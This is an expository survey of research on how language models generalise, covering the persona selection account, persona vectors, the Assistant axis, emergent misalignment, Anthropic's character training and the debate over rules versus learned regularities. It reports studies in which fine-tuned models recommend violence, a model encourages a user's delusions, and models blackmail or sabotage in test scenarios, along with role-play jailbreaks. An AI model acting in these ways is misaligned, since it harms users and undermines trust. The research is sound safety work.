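*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives Anthropic's version of the persona account, which builds on ideas other researchers had discussed since 2022. In this account, pretraining teaches a base model to represent the people whose words it predicts. A conversation between a user and an "Assistant" gives the model one more character to write. Even without post-training, a base model can write fairly helpful replies for this character if the prompt begins with some helpful conversations.

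Post-training then refines the character. For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this reply to this request. They predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too.

A strict version of this idea treats training as Bayesian updating. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ the request and $y$ the reply, then

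$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose the training examples are ordinary programming requests, and each reply contains a security hole that it does not mention. With invented numbers, the probabilities of three characters change like this:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing such a reply | After one example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 0.980 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.001 |
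| Careless amateur | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Saboteur | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

A saboteur would also give harmful advice about money or health, so the model should now give it too, although no example mentioned either subject. If the users had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, all three characters would have supplied it, so their probabilities would have stayed the same. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong, but they expect real training to work roughly this way.

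On this account, plain statements about the Assistant should also change its behaviour. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a language model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

A company that wants to keep its system prompt private could train the model to claim ignorance of the prompt or to decline to reveal it. Both replies protect the prompt, but the claim of ignorance is a lie. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that training the model to claim ignorance would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. They do not report testing this prediction.

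Proponents of the persona account don't claim that a persona explains everything an assistant does. Anthropic's summary, *The persona selection model*, accepts that some of Claude's human-like manner comes from training it directly to be conversational and warm, which is how the habit account explains it.

### Traits and characters in the activations

If the persona account is right, researchers should be able to find characters and their traits in a model's activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for traits using persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure starts from a plain-language description of a trait and, as for the refusal directions, computes the difference between the mean activations with and without the trait.

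Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a vector brings out its trait, and both prompts and fine-tuning can move the activations along it. The persona account predicts that both can have this effect, because a prompt and a training example each provide evidence about the character. But a vector for a single trait can't show that courtesy, caution and honesty belong together.

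In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters by having three open chat models play 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost. They generated 1,200 replies for each role, averaged the activations for each role, and found the directions in which these averages varied most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation.

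The main direction ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the order of the roles was nearly the same in all three models. The models' default replies lay only 3 percent of the full range from the consultant end, but much nearer the middle on the other leading directions.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant axis as the mean activation for default replies minus the mean for the roles. This axis was similar to the main direction, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layers. Part of this similarity may come from the study's design, because some of the role averages came from replies in which the model played a role halfheartedly and still called itself an AI.

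When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models' completions of "My job is to" described supportive professions, such as therapy and consulting, more often and religious callings less often. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a helpful professional character, which post-training adapts into an AI assistant.

In one of their test conversations, hedging changed along with other behaviour. A simulated user kept telling Qwen 3 32B that it was conscious. At first the model hedged, with replies such as "I am not aware in the way you are". Its activations then moved away from the Assistant end, and the hedges disappeared. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, the model encouraged the user's theories and wrote "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

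Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while preventing the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end, a method they call activation capping:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $3v$ to an activation at 2 and leaves an activation at 7 unchanged. With capping, the model hedged again and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. On 1,100 prompts that used role-play to obtain harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of such answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

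The same axis can affect both hedging and harmful answers, as we would expect if they belonged to one character. But the evidence on hedging is only a case study, and the axis measures how far a role is from the Assistant rather than how well it behaves. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

The character also depends heavily on the conversation. The content of a user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for practical help kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's nature moved them away from it.

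### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues ran the training experiment that best fits the persona account. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes recommended violence or called for the end of humanity. Researchers call this surprising result emergent misalignment.

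*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two control experiments that did not produce broad misalignment. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code with an educational purpose. If learning to write insecure code were enough to cause the misalignment, the educational version should have caused it too. On the persona account, an openly educational purpose means that the code no longer suggests its writer is a saboteur.

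In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with secure and insecure code on four models. They asked eight open questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 (least aligned) to 100 (most aligned).

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
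| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so not all of their decline comes from the security holes.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find the cause, they compared 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features in the model before and after fine-tuning, then steered it with the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

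Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning had also weakened features for the assistant's identity.

These results support the persona account, but the misaligned models don't all behave like the same character. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. The factual errors came from a feature for sarcasm. Several bad characters could be involved, but the account predicts little if researchers can choose any mixture of characters after seeing the results.

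Costa and Vicente found changes that a switch of character does not explain. They had the models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a Himalayan tour guide. Before further training, GPT-4o gave 19 percent of its answers at the extremes of the scale. This rose to 48 percent after training on secure code and to 73 percent after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent when it answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, so the training seems to have damaged its general ability to portray characters.

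When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated both highly. The misaligned models had not simply adopted one of the toxic characters in the test.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) proposes an explanation closer to the habit account. It measured the distance between each test question and the centre of the training data in the base model's activations. Fine-tuned models tended to give worse answers to questions closer to that centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The update on the museum sentence spread in the same way, to sentences with similar vectors, without involving a character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations on test questions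 before the narrow training could predict its scores afterwards.

A new persona might appear most clearly on questions like those in its training, so a weaker effect on less similar questions does not rule one out. However, the same paper found no misalignment direction that worked across models with different training. The toxic persona feature did work across many fine-tuned models, but they were all versions of GPT-4o.

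### Whether the behaviours change together

If fine-tuning replaces one character with another, many behaviours should change in a recognisable pattern. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

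$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the behaviour became as common as it could be. Deception rose in every model. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions, 68 percent had shifts that differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Refusal did not follow the other behaviours closely. In Ministral-3-14B, the average shift across the eight behaviours was 0.565, but the refusal rate fell by only 6.3 percentage points. The rate changed even less in the other models, and in some it rose. These are averages over all 13 datasets, so increases on some could have cancelled decreases on others. Still, they give little sign that refusing is tied to the rest of a model's good behaviour.

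Small details of training can have large effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained models on only 5 percent of the bad examples, and the misalignment rate was about 20 percent or as high as 60 percent, depending on which examples it selected. Under the persona account, some examples could be better evidence of a bad character than others, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

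Recovery from misalignment is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1 percent with fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which could mean that the original Assistant was still available. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly rapid recovery in its own experiments but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training replies.

Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation of emergent misalignment comes from different models, data and training methods, so the explanations cannot be compared directly using existing results.

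### How far good character carries over

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as readily as bad behaviour did in these experiments. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their test put the model in fictional situations where it could use tools to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These are the results for Sonnet 4:

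| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

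Unlike the test, the advice conversations involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma. If the training had taught only a habit of giving good advice in a chat, it should have had little effect on how the model itself acted. The result is easier to explain if the training shaped a persona, since someone who advises others against blackmail is less likely to commit it.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

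Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. In these audits, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model with the advice training did best. The examples of similar dilemmas seem to have taught a narrow habit, even though they showed the right behaviour thousands of times.

Almost all of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is why the model misbehaved when it had tools. They suggest the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to some training chats made the model improve faster on the test, even though it never needed the tools in those chats.

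The researchers then tried to change what the model had learned about AI characters by training it on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. But such training did not fully unite the model with the character, since models still gave different answers afterwards to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

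Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and warn that they could become less effective as models get more capable. Their tests also cover a limited set of situations, so a model that passes them all might still cause harm in others.

### Weighing the two accounts

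The persona account is the better explanation when an example's meaning matters more than its form. It explains why training on insecure code was harmless when the code had an educational purpose, and why training on advice to users changed how Claude acted with tools. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to pretraining data. The finished assistants behaved better or worse accordingly.

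In other findings, the behaviour looks more like habit. Training on dilemmas improved a model's behaviour in similar dilemmas but not in the audits, and training in chats did not prepare it to use tools. Marks and colleagues note that post-training also creates some new features, under 1 percent of the total in one study. Many of these relate to refusal, false information or the format of the conversation, so post-training may add some of the refusing and correcting of users to the character that pretraining supplied.

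Marks and colleagues also describe a case in which a habit and a character seem to conflict. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its reply with "No", then corrected itself and apologised for the confusion. They suggest that the model expected the Assistant both to be knowledgeable and to answer "No" to such questions, and failed to reconcile the two. A simpler explanation is that training had left the model with a habit of answering "No". The apology is the sort of thing a courteous person would write.

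Both accounts of the common voice could therefore be partly right. A persona may supply much of the wording, while more specific mechanisms, such as those that detect harm or an unfamiliar name, determine when the model refuses or hedges. This would fit the small changes in refusal rates after narrow fine-tuning.

Researchers could test the persona account directly by training two copies of a model to refuse the same requests, one courteously and the other curtly, in replies of equal length. They would then ask both copies factual questions unrelated to the refusals. If the courteous copy did not hedge or apologise more than the curt one, that would count against the persona account. If it did, even on questions that produced activations very different from those produced by the training data, separate habits would be a poor explanation.

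Such a result could still come from a general preference for polite words, so the researchers would also need to vary the pretraining. They could train one base model on text in which courteous people often hedge, and another on text in which courteous people rarely do. If the persona account is right, the same training in courteous refusal should then make the first model hedge more than the second.

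## Whether learned regularities amount to rules

A model that refuses every request for help with a burglary behaves as if it followed a rule. Whether it does follow one depends on the meaning of "rule", which has at least three senses.

### Three senses of "rule"

A system can look up a stored rule and apply it. ELIZA did this with templates, so editing a template changed the reply.

A rule can also merely describe behaviour. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a 1986 chapter by the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, gives the example of a honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from balls of wax pressing against one another. We can state a rule for the shape of the cells, but that rule isn't stored anywhere in the wax.

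Finally, a system can carry out a procedure that is not written down anywhere. The invented danger feature for bleach and ammonia, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3b + 3a - 4)$, is active only when a request mentions both. The network checks for both through its weights, without a stored instruction to do so. This procedure is more than a description of the network's behavior, because changing it changes the result predictably. If we replace the 4 with a 2, the feature responds to either chemical alone, and with a 7 it never responds.

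A rule in a system prompt is a mixed case, because the rule is written down but learned weights determine its effect.

### The English past tense

Psychologists and linguists argued about these senses of "rule" long before chatbots, and their main example was the English past tense. Young children often say "came" correctly, then say "comed" for a while, and later return to "came". They can also form "ricked", which they cannot have memorised, from the invented verb "rick". Many researchers concluded that children acquire a stored rule, even though they can't state it.

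Rumelhart and McClelland trained a small network to show that a stored rule was unnecessary. Its input was the sound of a verb, encoded as features of overlapping three-sound pieces, and its output was the past tense in the same code. Each input unit had a connection to each output unit, and all the weights started at zero. An output unit switched on with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{net} - \theta)/T}}$$

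where "net" is the sum of the weights from the active inputs, $\theta$ is a learned threshold and $T$ sets how random the response is. After each verb, training raised the weights into units that should have been on and lowered the weights into units that should have been off.

An example with invented weights shows how one such network handles both regular and irregular verbs. Suppose the output unit for a final "d" sound receives 2 from "ends in a voiced sound" and −3 from "ends in -ing", with $\theta = 0$ and $T = 1$. For "hug", the sum is 2 and the unit switches on with a probability of 0.88, which fits the past tense "hugged". For "cling", both inputs apply, so the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.27, which fits "clung". The network has no list of exceptions and never classifies a verb as regular or irregular.

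Rumelhart and McClelland's network learned the past tenses of several hundred verbs and, like children, went through a phase of regularising irregular ones. On 86 verbs it had never seen, it produced over 90 percent of the sound features correctly. For "weep" it produced both "weeped" and "wept". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that their account did not require a rule to be "anything more than a description of the language".

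In 1988 Pinker and Prince published a long list of objections in *On Language and Connectionism*. Some concerned the same test results, which look quite different depending on how one counts. The network could give several answers for a verb, each with a strength. The correct past tense was among the answers above a chosen strength for 60 of the 72 regular verbs in the test, but it was the only such answer for just 48. Pinker and Prince emphasised the other 24. The network gave "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and had no answer above the chosen strength for "jump".

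They traced these failures to the lack of a variable that could stand for any verb stem. The rule "add -d to the stem" works whatever sounds the stem contains, but this network could respond only to sounds it had learned about. Its code also couldn't distinguish some words. In the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but the code represented both as the same set of three-sound pieces.

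They also argue that any network that receives only sounds cannot produce the right past tense for both "ring" and "wring", because the two words sound the same but become "rang" and "wrung". This shows that the network needed more information about each word, though not that it needed a stored rule.

Pinker and Prince also pointed out that a network can implement rules. A computer that proves theorems follows rules of logic, but those rules aren't visible in its circuit diagram. Similarly, a network may still follow a rule at a higher level of organisation even if researchers find none in its individual weights.

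Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell's *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) tested a more modern network on 4,039 verbs. The network processed sounds in order, so it could distinguish words like *algal* and *algalgal*. It correctly formed the past tense of about 99 percent of the regular verbs it had not been trained on and produced no blends like "ated". Its errors on unfamiliar irregular verbs were all regularisations such as "throwed". A rule-learning program got every regular verb right but never preferred an irregular form, even for irregular verbs in its training data. Kirov and Cotterell deliberately left aside whether their network used rules.

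They also reported that the network's answers for invented verbs resembled people's, but this finding held up less well. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting weights. It remained accurate on real verbs, but its correlation with people's answers for regular forms of invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Even 50 networks combined matched people's answers less closely than an older rule-based model did. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for Spanish, using invented verbs that 107 native speakers had also completed.

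The 1986 network extended a pattern to new verbs without a stored rule, but its critics showed that it had not mastered the past tense. Later networks mastered most of it, which removed the objection that networks can't learn such a pattern. Researchers still dispute how people form the past tense. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won, although they noted that many areas of language research had absorbed the 1986 network's main ideas. The comparison with people matters less for language models, because a model could use a general procedure that no person uses.

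### Analogy and procedure in language models

Regular patterns cannot show whether a model applies a rule or compares each new word with similar words it has stored, because both methods give the same answers. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines a less regular pattern, the choice between *-ity* and *-ness* when an adjective becomes a noun. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings and recorded which noun the language model GPT-J preferred. They fitted a rule-learning program and an analogy program to GPT-J's training data and compared the programs' choices with GPT-J's. Each program had one version that counted each distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence.

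| Adjective ending | Agreement with rules: words / occurrences | Agreement with analogy: words / occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% / 89.3% | 89.3% / 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% / 99.7% | 99.7% / 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% / 66.2% | 62.2% / 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% / 61.3% | 61.0% / 70.3% |

Most adjectives similar to the invented word "pepulative" form nouns in *-ity*, but "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", as did an analogy program that counted how often each word occurred. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples. As further support, they found that it is sensitive to the frequency of individual words even where the pattern is regular.

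The table supports analogy less firmly than this conclusion suggests. For *-ive*, the best analogy program did not do significantly better than the best rule program. Even the program that best matched GPT-J on *-ous* disagreed with it on about 30 percent of the words, so GPT-J may be doing something that neither program captures.

The choice between "a" and "an" is more regular and gives clearer evidence of a general procedure. English speakers use "an" before a vowel sound, regardless of spelling, as in "an hour" but "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this distinction in the learned table that turns tokens into vectors. They trained a linear classifier only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour". It classified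 129 of 132 exceptions correctly across three small models. After they removed the classifier's direction from the vectors, a new classifier could not reliably find the distinction.

Kim and Lee tested whether the models used this direction by inventing tokens, for which the models could not have memorised an article. They drew random vectors that resembled those of real words and changed only their position along the direction. They put each token into a Chinese sentence for the models to translate into English. The models preferred "a" when the vector was on the consonant side and "an" when it was on the vowel side.

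A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the next word. Kim and Lee found that activations at that point already contained a forecast of that word, and that shifting the forecast along the direction separating vowel from consonant sounds reversed up to 84 to 90 percent of the choices, depending on the model. But the models could use this distinction without being able to report it. When they were asked directly whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, shifting the word's representation along the same direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on their answers.

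Kim and Lee use "rule-like" only for the behaviour and do not claim that the models apply a symbolic rule. Their experiments do more than describe that behaviour, though, because changing one step of the process also changed the choice between "a" and "an". The preference for "a" was stronger, probably because most English words begin with a consonant. A general procedure can still show the effects of word frequency.

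### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds numbers by a procedure that it doesn't report. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

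This works because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number with the right last digit is within 5 of it. For an estimate of 92, the candidates 85, 95 and 105 are 7, 3 and 13 away, so the answer is 95. The method therefore correctly adds any two numbers, as long as the estimate is that accurate.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the sum in this conversation contained the same features as before, not the steps the model had described. The school method accurately describes the model's answers but not how it produced them. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while its ability to add developed separately during training.

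The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. In academic citations, it helps predict the year in which a journal volume appeared. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

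A result can also serve as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 plus 5 would normally make the model write "9", but other features detect that a multiplication remains, and the model writes "27". This flexibility is hard to explain as a memorised link between a question and its answer. However, the graphs don't show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

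### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to continue games with legal moves. A probe could recover the state of the board from the model's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves often changed to fit that board.

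That first study needed a nonlinear probe, because linear ones did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the labels were the problem. The model represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, not as black or white. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $s$ be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The colour is then the product

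$$\text{colour} = m \times s$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, so it can't compute this product, but it can read $m$ directly.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found similar representations of the board in all of them, which they regard as considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that Othello-GPT does more than exploit superficial statistics, partly because it made legal moves in branches of the game that were missing from its training data.

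Other researchers examined the network's internals and argued in 2024 that it computes the state of the board using many local heuristics. A made-up example is "if the last move was C4, D4 was yours and E4 is mine, then D4 is now mine". A network might learn many separate versions of the same principle for different squares, whereas a person applies one version to every line on the board.

The test with missing branches doesn't decide between these accounts, because an unfamiliar game still consists mostly of familiar local patterns, and a good collection of heuristics would also pass. A successful probe doesn't decide between them either. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe worked even on a model with a single layer, which has little room to replay a game move by move.

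Both accounts may be right about different things, since the model could assemble a usable board from many local heuristics and then choose its moves from that board. Their predictions differ most for rare positions, such as those where one move traps long lines in several directions. A general method should handle these as well as any others, but a collection of heuristics should fail on those it doesn't cover. Because such positions are uncommon, average accuracy on ordinary games is weak evidence for either account.

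### What "statistical regularity" leaves open

Language models learn from statistical regularities, but that leaves open what their weights compute. For example, a network could learn to add two numbers from 0 to 99 by memorising the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs. It could also learn a table of sums for the 100 pairs of last digits and a way of estimating the total, which would work for pairs it had never seen. Both methods would reduce its prediction loss, and Claude seems to have learned something closer to the second.

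Researchers need cases where shallow association and a general procedure give different answers to tell the two apart. One such case is the choice of article before "hour", where the spelling suggests "a" but the sound requires "an". Tests without such cases can be misleading, as with some metaphor tests that models can answer from surface cues.

Replacing one last-digit sum with another at an intermediate step changed the model's answer for the year of volume 36 of *Polymer* from 1995 to 1998. This makes sense if the model was adding, but should not have happened if it had memorised the year.

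Researchers can also check whether a behaviour depends on things that would be irrelevant if it followed a rule. McClelland and Patterson compare what symbolic rules and networks predict about the past tense. A symbolic rule should appear suddenly and apply to every stem regardless of its sound or meaning. According to them, people learn the regular past tense gradually, and the stem's sound and meaning influence how they use it. This counts against a single uniform rule but not against every general procedure, because a procedure made of weights can develop gradually and work better for common words than for rare ones.

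The same approach could test refusal. A researcher could invent two cleaning products, tell the model that mixing them gives off a toxic gas, and ask for an advertisement for using them together. A model that had memorised a list of dangerous pairs would write the advertisement, while one with a general procedure that leads from danger to refusal should decline. In a control version, the prompt would say that each product gives off a toxic gas only when mixed with a third one. A model that still declined would probably be reacting to the word "toxic".

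### Abilities that appear suddenly

As Havlík recounts, Jason Wei and colleagues used "emergent" in a different sense in 2022, for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones don't. A model's average success at predicting text improves smoothly with size, so researchers can extrapolate it from smaller models. But on some tasks, performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply.

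In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
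| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A researcher who plots only whole answers would think a new ability had suddenly appeared, even though the model had been improving all along. The steep rise still matters to users because they usually need the whole answer to be right.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous metrics. In 2024, Sheng Lu and colleagues attributed supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. Havlík objects that a prompt has an effect only through the network that processes it, so an ability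 that depends on examples still belongs to the model.

A single model can also change abruptly during training. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and performs at chance on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples rises towards 100 percent. The network stays the same size throughout, so an increase in size can't be the cause.

The dispute is therefore narrower but still unresolved. Some jumps result from the choice of metric, while others remain under continuous metrics, and researchers still don't agree on a definition. Overall loss is much easier to forecast than the particular abilities a larger model will have. A sudden jump is also weak evidence about whether a model has learned a rule, since the table shows that steady improvement on single tokens can produce such a jump.

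### Whether the parts explain the whole

Havlík thinks that a network's abilities are emergent because nobody can derive them from its parts, and that definitions based on the shape of a graph overlook this. Each neuron does simple arithmetic, but the neurons interact in nonlinear ways, and there is no analytical way to get from a description of every neuron to the abilities of the whole, or from the abilities back to the neurons.

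Havlík draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a system weakly emergent if we can derive its later states only by simulating it. Bedau's example is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly change state depending on their neighbours. To find out what the grid will look like after many steps, we may have to run them all. Havlík suggests that, similarly, we can learn which abilities training will produce in a neural network only by training it. He therefore expects that even with a detailed mechanistic account, we could not, in principle, deduce how a model generalises.

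One objection is that we can understand a system completely and still be unable to predict it without running it. Every cell in a cellular automaton follows an explicit rule that anyone can read. If such a system is weakly emergent, then we can't tell whether a network works by rules from the fact that it is weakly emergent.

Another objection is that researchers can study parts of intermediate size, such as the feature for 6 plus 9, instead of going directly from single neurons to the behaviour of the whole model. They can then predict the effect of changing one of these parts. Replacing the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9 should raise the last digit of the answer from 5 to 8, and it did.

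Havlík could reply that researchers found these features only by running the model on a great deal of text. This supports his claim that nobody could have foreseen the addition circuit from the arithmetic of single neurons. But it doesn't show that researchers can't explain the circuit once they have found it.
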